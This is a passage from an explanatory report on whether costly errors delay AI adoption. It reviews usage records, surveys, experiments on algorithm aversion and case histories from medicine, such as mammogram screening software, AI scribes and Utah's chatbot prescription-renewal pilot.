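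But asking whether AI replaced an employee's task doesn't establish whether it runs unattended. An insurer whose AI system drafts every claims letter has replaced a task, even if a clerk approves each letter before it goes out, while a spam filter runs unattended and may never have replaced anyone. The answers also don't include the losses a mistake would have caused, so nobody can tell whether the rare firms that replaced tasks chose safe ones. The Census Bureau already asks about 15 functions separately. To test the adoption claim properly, it would also have to ask, for each function, whether a person checks the output before it takes effect and how much the firm or its customers would lose from an undetected mistake.

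## Usage records: do costly errors reduce AI use?

The Census Bureau asks firms which functions use AI, but a function such as finance includes tasks in which mistakes have very different consequences. Chatbot records and surveys of workers cover single tasks, such as prescribing a drug or researching a precedent. If the risk of serious errors discourages people from using AI, AI use should be lower for such tasks than for others that AI could do equally well.

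### From a conversation to a task

Most studies of the work people actually do with AI rely on O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, their tasks and their working conditions. It lists about 19,000 tasks across nearly 900 occupations. Anthropic uses software to assign each conversation with its Claude models to the task that fits best, and publishes each task's share of all conversations.

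The software usually has no record of the user's job, which often determines the task a conversation should be filed under. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analysing data. In O\*NET this belongs under researching topics in the professor's field, but the software may file it under analysing data to identify trends, a task that O\*NET lists only for other occupations. Similarly, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract may appear in the records as an editor. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's records count as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of American workers have jobs for which O\*NET lists that task.

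A task's share of conversations also differs from the share of workers who use AI for it. In outline, Bick and colleagues give the relationship as:

conversations about a task = workers who do it × share who use AI for it × conversations each user needs

Suppose a million people write sales emails and 10% of them use AI to do it, while 50,000 surgeons plan operations and all of them use AI. If every user has the same number of conversations, the records will contain twice as many about sales emails as about operations. AI would then look more popular for sales emails, even though a larger share of the surgeons use it.

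### The gap between exposure and use

In a study published in March 2026, Anthropic compared tasks' exposure to AI with observed usage. It used ratings from 2023 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who scored a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would also require additional software, and 0 otherwise. By this measure, AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but in observed usage Claude covered only 33%.

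Part of the gap comes from how Anthropic measures use. It gives full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use where people work through a task with Claude. Tasks with too few conversations count as zero, and use of other companies' products isn't counted. If people used Claude for every task in these jobs but never fully automated one, the figure would be 50%. That would leave a gap of 44 percentage points even though nobody had avoided using Claude for fear of errors.

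In computing, tests also catch many mistakes before they do harm, so the risk of serious errors probably explains little of the remaining gap. It is a more plausible explanation in medicine, where a wrong drug refill can injure a patient. The 2023 ratings treat authorising refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. However, a refill also requires legal authority and access to pharmacy software, and Anthropic lists legal constraints and software requirements among the possible reasons for such gaps, along with human verification and the limits of the models. To separate the effect of serious errors from these other factors, researchers have to compare tasks that have similar exposure but differ in how serious their errors are.

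### A test with ratings made by a language model

Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, came closest to testing directly whether the consequences of errors affect AI use. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate O\*NET tasks from 1 to 10 on 35 features, including the potential impact of doing the task incorrectly, and compared the ratings with each task's share of Claude conversations. The strongest positive rank correlation with usage was only 0.173, for the need to generate ideas, and the strongest negative one was −0.135, for the predictability of outcomes. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

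The researchers also averaged the features in groups of five. The complexity group included the consequence of errors, the number of steps, how much the steps depend on each other, the range of skills and the time pressure. The tenth of tasks with the most AI use scored higher than the tenth with the least on both complexity and decision-making, which includes how important the decisions are. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what the adoption claim predicts.

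The error feature's own correlation with usage must be weak. Agarwal and colleagues list the three strongest positive correlations, the weakest of which is 0.151, and the two strongest negative ones, the weaker of which is −0.131. The error feature is not among them, so its correlation lies between these two values and accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in usage rankings.

A weak correlation here doesn't show that costly errors have little effect, because the sample seems to leave out tasks with no recorded AI use. It has 3,514 tasks, less than a fifth of O\*NET's list, and even the least used had 0.002% of conversations. If fear of errors kept people from ever using AI for a task, as it may for drug refills, that task would be missing from the analysis.

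The features also overlap, with correlations above 0.75 among the scores for complexity, cognitive demands and decision-making. Demanding tasks tend to have more serious errors, but a language model can also help more with them. This greater usefulness could hide any reduction in use caused by serious errors, because the analysis did not hold exposure fixed. Gemini's ratings are also a weak measure of how serious errors are, because they were based on short task descriptions that rarely show who checks the result or whether anyone can undo a mistake.

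### The regression that could settle the question

O\*NET's "consequence of error" rating measures how serious the result would usually be if a worker made a mistake that was not easy to correct, on a scale from 1 (not serious at all) to 5 (extremely serious). The rating covers both harm and the difficulty of undoing it, but O\*NET gives each occupation a single score, so a doctor's prescriptions and emails are rated the same.

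No published study seems to have regressed AI use on this rating with exposure held fixed. A researcher could estimate:

share using AI = a + b × error cost + c × exposure + d × (error cost × exposure) + controls

The controls would include pay, education, digitisation, confidentiality and the time needed to check an output. Error cost is multiplied by exposure because costly errors can't reduce the use of AI for work that it couldn't do anyway. If the adoption claim is right, d should be negative, meaning that exposure raises use less where error cost is higher.

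Using a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, Henseke (2026) found in *From Exposure to Adoption* that exposure to AI raised its use more among people who had a university education, did abstract work or had a say in workplace decisions. Workplace size and routine work made no such difference. The same method could test whether costly errors weaken the link between exposure and use.

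The result would depend on the exposure measure. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) used language models to judge what AI could do, both in principle and given economic, regulatory and organisational constraints, and kept the more conservative answer. Because costly errors are one reason for those constraints, controlling for this score would remove part of the effect being measured. Controlling for regulation creates the same problem, so it would be best to report results with and without that control.

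Ratings of how serious an error would be in each task would allow a stronger test, because researchers could compare different tasks done by the same person. This would remove the effect of some people using AI much more than others. Bick and colleagues found that the task explained only 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, while the task and the worker together explained 44%. O\*NET's score can't be used for this comparison because it is the same for all of a person's tasks.

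Error cost could still matter a lot despite the 11% figure, because a large effect can explain a small share of the variation. Suppose 30% of workers use AI for tasks where errors do little harm and 10% use it for tasks where errors are costly, with both kinds of task equally common. Costly errors would then cut use by two thirds but explain only about 6% of the variation, because most of the variation would be between people doing the same kind of task.

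### Tasks and jobs with similar exposure

Bick and colleagues' data allow a rougher comparison with exposure held fixed. They surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Each saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation and reported which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. The researchers then calculated how much use exposure alone would predict for each task, and listed those with the largest gaps. For eight of the tasks on their list, the prediction was the same, 27.8%:

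| Task | Workers who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Developing models of systems, processes or products | 55.5% |
| Developing business or marketing plans | 52.1% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 50.1% |
| Evaluating whether projects are feasible | 49.8% |
| Preparing health or medical documents | 14.6% |
| Ordering medical tests or procedures | 14.3% |
| Helping people get additional services | 12.3% |
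| Estimating project costs | 10.7% |

The medical tasks fit the claim that AI is used first where errors are more tolerable. So do prescribing treatments, at 4.9% against a predicted 25.5%, and checking documents for accuracy or compliance, at 7.9% against 27.6%. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a Washington Center for Equitable Growth column for general readers, says that privacy rules and the consequences of errors are major considerations in both tasks, but it does not test which matters more.

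Other tasks fit this pattern less well. A mistake in estimating a project's cost can lose a company about as much as a mistake in judging its feasibility, but people use AI nearly five times as often for judging feasibility. Workers who test sites or materials for environmental hazards use it four times as often as exposure predicts, although a missed hazard can make people ill. These tasks are also the extremes of a long list, where chance has the most influence, so they can't show how strong the relationship is overall.

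Neither the harm errors can do nor the time it takes to check for them explains the level of AI use in legal research, prescribing and document reading alike. A false precedent can damage a client's case, but a lawyer can look it up before relying on it, so checking time better explains the early use of AI in legal research. Harm better explains prescribing, where few doctors use AI even though many doses are quick to check. The task with the highest use, at 61.3%, is reading documents to gather technical information, which is slow to check properly.

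AI use by occupation often contradicts the claim that people use AI less where mistakes do more harm. Most mistakes by receptionists and data entry keyers do modest harm, but both groups use AI less than their exposure predicts. Only 7.6% of receptionists use it, compared with a predicted 54%, and 26.7% of data entry keyers do, compared with a predicted 56.1%. Chief executives and information security analysts, whose mistakes can be very expensive, use AI at rates of 79.7% and 85.4%, far above their predicted rates. Bick and colleagues think autonomy may explain this, because people who decide how to do their own work can try new tools. These people can also choose to use AI in the parts of the job where errors matter least, which an occupation's average would hide.

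The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* uses Claude's records from August 2025 to compare occupations. It divides each group's share of conversations by its share of American employment, so a score of 1 means the group uses Claude in proportion to its size. Writers and other media workers scored 12.3, lawyers and judges 0.7, and doctors, nurses and others who diagnose and treat patients 0.2. If writing and legal work are about equally exposed to AI, as seems plausible, the difference between writers and lawyers looks like strong evidence that costly errors reduce use.

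But the same table shows equally large differences between jobs with similar error costs. University teachers scored 5.5 and schoolteachers 0.3. Business operations specialists scored 0.2, the same as doctors and nurses. The way the software assigns conversations could also explain much of the difference between writers and lawyers. If one percentage point of all Claude use came from lawyers but was counted as writers' use, correcting the error would shrink the difference from about eighteen-fold to between four- and five-fold. Bick and colleagues found that half of the people who research the law use AI for it, which also suggests that lawyers are not such light users.

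### How the choice of product changes the answer

Claude's users differ from the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut's *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer product and 52% on its business channel, but only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. Claude's records could therefore show less AI use where errors are costly merely because Claude is popular with programmers, who can test their work.

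Yin and Ogut measured how much the choice of usage data affects research on employment. They estimated how employment changed after 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, then repeated the calculation with conversation shares from different releases of Claude's data and from Microsoft Copilot, changing nothing else. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9 across ten versions, and switching from Claude's consumer product to its business channel reversed its sign. Adjusting the Claude data to match the mix of jobs in the workforce shrank the estimate by 93%. The same adjustment shrank it by 42% with Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. Yin and Ogut did not study whether costly errors reduce AI use, but an estimate of that effect would have the same weakness if it relied on one company's records.

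Bick and colleagues' survey is a useful check on the records because it includes people who don't use AI and covers every product. Each task's share of AI use in the survey correlated only weakly with its share in the records, at 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. The companies' records also correlate weakly with one another, at between 0.08 and 0.38. Differences in users explain only part of this, because the software that sorts conversations by task also assigns too many to a few general tasks. The ten most common tasks account for between 46% and 61% of use in the companies' records, but only 22% in the survey.

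The survey also has weaknesses. Its respondents come from an online panel, which the researchers weight to resemble the workforce. Respondents can report only the AI they know they are using, so a doctor whose record system drafts notes automatically might not count that as AI use. Even so, the survey is better than any company's records for showing whether people avoid AI for tasks where errors are costly, because it measures what share of the people who do a task use AI for it.

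### Unattended use

In theory, costly errors should discourage unattended use more than reviewed use. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied where people hand work over to agents by analysing about 888,000 "skill" files from the code-sharing site GitHub, each containing instructions for an AI agent to do a particular kind of work. They scored each occupation by how closely its O\*NET tasks resembled the files' descriptions. The scores ranged from 0.04 for oral surgeons to 0.19 for computer programmers.

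Differences in how much existing AI tools could speed up an occupation's tasks explained 44% of the variation in these scores. With this potential speedup and pay held fixed, occupations that require at least a master's degree scored 0.025 lower than those that require a bachelor's degree. That difference is large, since the middle half of all occupations scored between 0.09 and 0.12. Scores rose with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay in those that require more.

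Costly errors could produce this pattern, since many of the best-paid jobs that require advanced degrees are in medicine. Lee and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which their data can't separate. The work may be hard to write down as instructions, or professionals may withhold instructions to control how fast others can automate it. GitHub's contributors are also mostly technically skilled early adopters, who have little reason to publish instructions for dentists. A skill file shows that someone wants an agent to do a task, but not whether anyone checks the result.

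Anthropic (2026) reports that businesses connecting their own software to Claude are far more likely than users of its chatbot site to hand over whole tasks, and have less need for a person in the loop, so records of this business use come closer to showing unattended use. Between November 2025 and February 2026, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of this traffic. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, where a mistake usually costs little. The other was trading and market monitoring, where a mistake can cost a great deal. Some of these trading systems only propose investments or keep traders informed, so a person may still make the decision. A trading firm also sees its losses quickly and bears most of them itself, which makes it more tolerant of errors than one would expect from the sums involved.

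A later Anthropic report, which includes data from spring 2026, rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided for itself. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code, its programming agent, than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the average difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. A blog post, for example, typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products but a single prompt in Claude Code. An error in a blog post is about equally serious either way, so the product must affect delegation independently of how serious an error would be. The ratings also measure how many choices Claude made, not whether anyone checked its work. Translation gets a low rating because the original text determines most of the result, even if the user can't read that result.

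None of these sources records how serious a mistake would have been, so they can't show whether severity predicts unattended use better than it predicts any use. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of its agents' actions appeared irreversible. To tell whether people keep agents away from mistakes they can't undo, we would need to compare that figure with the same work done by hand. If only 0.5% of a programmer's own actions are irreversible, for example, then agents take irreversible actions at a higher rate than the programmer does.

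## Experiments and attitude surveys: how people respond to AI errors

Usage records show that few doctors use AI to prescribe treatments, but they don't show whether fear of a serious mistake is the reason. An experimenter can test this more directly by varying how often the AI fails, or how serious a failure is, and seeing whether people still choose to use it.

### How people react to more errors

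Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 American adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves, and earned $0.50 for each one it drew correctly. The computer set a random price for each diagram, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

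More errors reduced the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a fall of $0.20 instead of $0.06. Success also depended on the participants' own instructions, which may explain part of the difference. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also found that people changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy only about half as much as the evidence justified.

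Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Only people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI seemed to bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

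The experiment shows that the number of errors affects demand, but it doesn't show how much the size of the loss from each error does. A failure always cost a participant the price of the attempt, which was less than 50 cents. In terms of the break-even rule, Anthis and colleagues varied the AI's error rate and held the loss per error fixed. Someone who would still bid for the tool after five bad diagrams might refuse to use it after one bad drug dose.

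### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

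MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an attempt to reconcile these results by pooling 163 studies of 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI to humans only if they thought it was more capable and did not think the decision required attention to someone's personal circumstances. They were therefore happy for AI to detect fraud but resisted it in therapy and medical diagnosis. The supplement to the analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, lists other influences the researchers tested, such as study design and the country's unemployment rate, but not how serious an error would be. Diagnosis is both personal and high-stakes, so the analysis can't show which of the two makes people prefer a doctor.

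*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a slight aversion to AI on average. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business, as one would expect if people worry about serious errors. But people also reacted worst to robots and other AI with a physical form, which may explain some of the aversion in transport. Aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years, so it may delay adoption less now than the early experiments suggest.

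Experiencing a failure doesn't always put people off using AI either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 365 ratings of ways in which AI agents can fail. People who had experienced a failure rated it less severe than did people who only thought it plausible, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the failure was manageable, or people who worry less about failures may delegate more and so experience more of them.

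### What people say they want

*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* reports a September 2024 survey that asked how important accuracy was in AI tools. Of the 170 respondents who answered for both settings, 24.1% called it extremely important at work and 8.8% in personal life. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 3.80). The abstract mistakenly gives z = 6.29, which the tables report for the gap between the shares who called accuracy very or extremely important (67.0% at work and 32.9% in personal life). Twenty-nine people gave the top rating only for work, and three gave it only for personal life.

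These answers are stated attitudes, and the survey didn't define accuracy. Someone can call accuracy extremely important and still use a tool that often makes mistakes. The gap between the two settings also doesn't show how people respond to serious errors, because both settings include trivial and serious tasks.

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked nearly 1,000 Americans about one of 100 tasks each. The choices were doing the task without AI, leading with AI's help, letting AI lead with human help, and full automation. No task had an average answer close to full automation.

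People's preferences were much more strongly correlated with their trust in AI than with the risk of the task. The correlation with trust in the AI's ability was 0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would ask someone else to do. The correlation with the harm a failure would cause was not significant for the first set of tasks and −0.11 for the second, and the latter was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of relationships they had tested. For example, respondents rated scheduling an important business meeting as riskier than reading a bedtime story to their child, but were much more willing to delegate it.

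The high correlation with trust is partly to be expected, because "would you trust AI to do this reliably?" is close to "would you let AI do this?" Some comparisons between tasks also suggest that stakes matter. For example, people wanted less AI involvement in planning treatment for cancer than for flu, although only about five people rated each of these tasks.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise for AI agents, with 289 American adults and 45 tasks. Respondents rated how much of each task they wanted AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37 and mental health 1.51. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95, almost the same as creative work at 1.93, although medical errors can do much more harm. People also wanted less automation when they feared it would make their lives less fulfilling, so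 low demand for AI in creative work need not reflect fear of errors.

Once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust and other factors, a task's effect on other people's well-being did not predict how much automation respondents wanted, though trust strongly did. This doesn't show that stakes are unimportant. If serious consequences make people trust AI less, holding trust fixed hides part of their effect. The analysis also removed average differences between areas such as travel and medicine, which account for much of the variation in stakes. Lubars and Tan's simple correlations avoid both problems, but the relationship between stakes and desired automation was still weak.

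### Experiments that raise the stakes

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, ran an experiment with 143 German students in November 2020. Each student imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should provide its service. For three groups the service was serious: driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal files. For the others it was matching couples, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. All the students learned that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the expert 60%. They then drew a card to determine whether their choice had succeeded, and earned €4 if it had.

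Only 50.7% of students chose the algorithm for the serious services, compared with 70.8% for the trivial ones, although choosing the expert cost an average of €0.40 whatever the service. Filiz and colleagues call this "the tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people rejected the better option most often where failure would do the most harm. In the story about MRI scans, the doctors would fail in 40 of every 100 cases and the algorithm in 30.

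However, the six services differ in more than their stakes, and students may have doubted that a computer could outperform a doctor. Filiz and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Renier and colleagues, which varied how badly an algorithm's mistake would affect someone, such as a person wrongly refused a job or a loan, and found no effect on aversion to the algorithm.

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people to act as managers and assign projects to a human worker or an AI system. The scenario stayed the same, but each project was labeled low, medium or high stakes. Participants saw how accurate the worker would be compared with the AI, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual work.

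At low stakes, it took about three points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy. This rose to four points at medium stakes and six at high stakes. An AI's ten-point lead in accuracy, for example, took about 30 points of enjoyment to offset at low stakes and 61 at high stakes. Higher stakes therefore made people favour whichever candidate was more accurate, even if it was the AI. The 21 language models that Collins and colleagues tested did the same, and most adjusted more sharply than people did.

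The two experiments measured different things, so this result need not contradict the German one. The trade-off between accuracy and enjoyment can't show whether people prefer a human when both candidates are equally accurate. Collins and colleagues' projects were also abstract, so participants had little to go on except the figures, whereas a story about MRI scans brings to mind what people already believe about doctors and computers. Buyers of real systems are probably more like the students, since they rarely have accuracy figures they fully believe.

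*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) tested whether people check AI's work more carefully when the stakes are higher. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, with AI advice that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and that a £1.50 bonus depended on their accuracy. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. The two groups trusted the AI about equally.

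Johnson suggests that people who felt unsure of their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. The sample was small and had no medical experts, who might be better at recognising bad advice. Still, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar problem. When people could consult AI, they were almost never willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, even if they were paid for accuracy. If reviewers in hospitals behave this way, they will catch fewer errors than their organisations expect.

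### What an error costs the person deciding

For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who had worked in journalism, law, medicine or the public sector, or had studied those fields closely. They identified four influences on whether professionals adopt AI: their background, their view of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on their organisation and the people it serves. Interviewees worried about lawsuits, their professional licences and their reputations. They were more comfortable with administrative uses, which they described as low-stakes, and with output that was easy to check. One pointed out that if AI gives you a wrong spreadsheet formula, you find out as soon as you try it.

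Whether professionals used AI depended on more than the consequences of errors. Lawyers use it to search case documents, even though missing an important one can have serious legal repercussions, whereas doctors seldom use similar tools to search patients' histories. Yu and colleagues found that lawyers thought the tools made research more efficient, which can also reduce clients' bills, while doctors doubted that the tools were safe or added much. Only two interviewees represented law, so this comparison is better evidence of how professionals reason than of how common each use is.

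### When perceived tolerance differs from actual cost

People act on the error rates and losses they believe in, so their tolerance for errors may not match the actual losses. Suppose the hospital's dosing system makes errors on 0.05% of doses, half the staff's rate, but managers believe its rate is 0.2%. That is above the hospital's 0.12% limit for unattended use but far below its 2.3% limit for reviewed use, so they would accept the system only with a reviewer. A misjudgement like this does the most damage where nobody has time to review each decision, because it can keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do.

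People can also underestimate what an error would cost. Suppose someone at home asks a chatbot about a medication dose and saves $20 by not consulting a professional. They assume a wrong answer would cost them $50, but the real loss would be $100,000. If the professional errs on 0.1% of doses, this person would accept an AI error rate of about 40%, when the limit should be 0.12%. Private users could therefore start using AI for medical decisions long before a hospital would approve it for the same purpose.

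People who exaggerate the risk of AI errors in serious work would adopt AI there later, as the adoption claim predicts, even where it already outperforms people. Too much confidence in AI would lead them to adopt it there sooner, and could reverse the predicted order. AI's late arrival in a dangerous field therefore doesn't show that the actual consequences of its errors caused the delay. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to AI is fading. If that continues, people may start using AI for serious work sooner, even if its errors become no rarer or less harmful.

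## Medicine and driving followed over time

AI may arrive late in a field because AI errors there do real harm, because people overestimate that harm, or because of regulation and habit. Following a single sector over time helps separate these explanations, since the same regulators and professions deal with each new use. Medicine and driving suit this approach because mistakes in both can kill, governments decide who may practise medicine or drive, and both fields used AI long before chatbots.

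### Doctors used AI on scans before notes

Doctors used AI to look for cancer long before they used it for paperwork, the opposite of the order error tolerance would predict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. By 2008 radiologists were using such software on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, appeared about two decades later than the mammogram software and spread widely only from 2023.

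Medicare had been paying extra for software-assisted mammograms since the early 2000s. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and false alarms were about equally common. Payment explains the software's spread better than accuracy does. The risk also looked small, because a radiologist still read every scan.

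Newer imaging tools mostly kept this arrangement. In 2018 the FDA authorised Viz.ai software that checks brain scans for signs of a major stroke and alerts a specialist. If it misses a stroke, the scan stays in the normal queue, so the patient is usually no worse off than without the software. From 2020, Medicare paid hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using it. By mid-2025 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,250 entries, roughly three quarters of them in radiology. The list doesn't show how often these authorised devices are used, but surveys of European radiologists found that the share using AI rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024.

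American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had once warned that medical schools should stop training radiologists (Armstrong and Shah, *Humans in the Loop*, 2026). Armstrong and Shah studied more than twenty companies, including some in health care, and found that generative AI tended to move workers from doing a task to supervising it.

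### Scribes spread faster

Once scribes worked well enough, they spread quickly. The Permanente Medical Group in California introduced one in October 2023. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney et al., 2025) reports that 7,260 of the group's doctors used it in about 2.6 million visits over 63 weeks, and estimates that it saved about 15,700 hours, or 22 seconds per visit. The saving per visit was small, but many doctors also valued being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

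In the American Medical Association's survey, the share of doctors using AI to help with diagnosis barely changed between 2023 and 2024, while the share using it for billing codes, charts or visit notes rose from 13% to 21%. This is what we would expect if AI is used first where errors are easier to tolerate, although note-taking also benefited most from improvements in language models.

Hospitals' adoption of AI does not follow a simple order from low-risk to high-risk uses. A federal survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. About nine in ten of those used it to predict which inpatients were at risk, where a missed warning can be fatal. Billing was the fastest-growing use, up 25 percentage points in a year, but from a much lower level.

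AI scribes need no FDA clearance if they only handle documentation, and a doctor is supposed to correct each note before signing it. Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two scribes in a randomised trial with 238 doctors. One cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other made no significant difference. Doctors reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically.

Some of these errors are hard to notice. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of transcripts. The Associated Press reported that year that an AI medical scribe based on Whisper deleted the original recordings to protect patients' privacy. A doctor who suspected that a sentence was invented could check it only against memory.

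### Why the danger of a missed cancer did not keep AI out

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women provides the best evidence on AI in a use where errors are very harmful. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

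Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, without increasing false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

These percentages are the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found either at screening or before the next one. Cancers that appear between screenings are more worrying because they either escaped detection or grew quickly. The AI group had about 1.55 of these per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the control group's 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI method as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it passed narrowly.

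These rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. But only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. The trial shows that the AI method was at least about as good as two radiologists and took far less work, but it has not yet shown that the method saves lives.

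In terms of the break-even rule, the savings were large and the existing error rate was high, since two trained readers together missed about a quarter of the cancers. A radiologist also remained in the process, so a missed cancer usually required both the AI and the radiologist to fail. But when the AI gave a scan a low score, the second radiologist never saw it, and nobody checked whether skipping the second reading was the right decision.

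### Medicine without a clinician's check

Unattended use in medicine also began earlier than one might expect. In 2016 the FDA approved an insulin pump that adjusts a diabetic patient's background dose every few minutes. Its controller was closer to a thermostat than to modern AI, but an error could kill the patient by delivering too much insulin. A sensor tracks the patient's glucose, and the pump can fall back on a preset dose, the kind of safe state that makes engineers willing to automate.

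In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and decides, without a doctor reading the image, whether the patient needs a specialist. It detected 87% of cases in a trial of 900 people. Many diabetic patients skip their yearly eye examination, so even an imperfect test can find disease that would otherwise go undetected. The disease usually develops slowly enough for the next test to find a case that the first one missed. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, received European approval for software that reports chest X-rays by itself, but only those it classes as normal with high confidence.

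These products spread slowly. Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found about 15,000 for AI tests for diabetic eye disease. The Permanente scribe was used in about 170 times as many visits in 63 weeks. Far more patients need a note than an eye test, and clinics had to buy cameras for the test. But payment does not explain the gap, because insurers had a billing code for the eye test from 2021 and paid nothing specific for scribes.

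*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The service, from Doctronic, began in January 2026. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

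Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's head said its members had learned of the launch from the news.

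At the launch, Politico reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and that the scheme excluded painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. If doctors found no errors in 250 prescriptions, that would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 1.2%. If one renewal in 200 were harmful, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing no harmful ones in 250. A review of that size may be enough for a skin cream, but it is weak evidence that renewals of a heart drug are safe.

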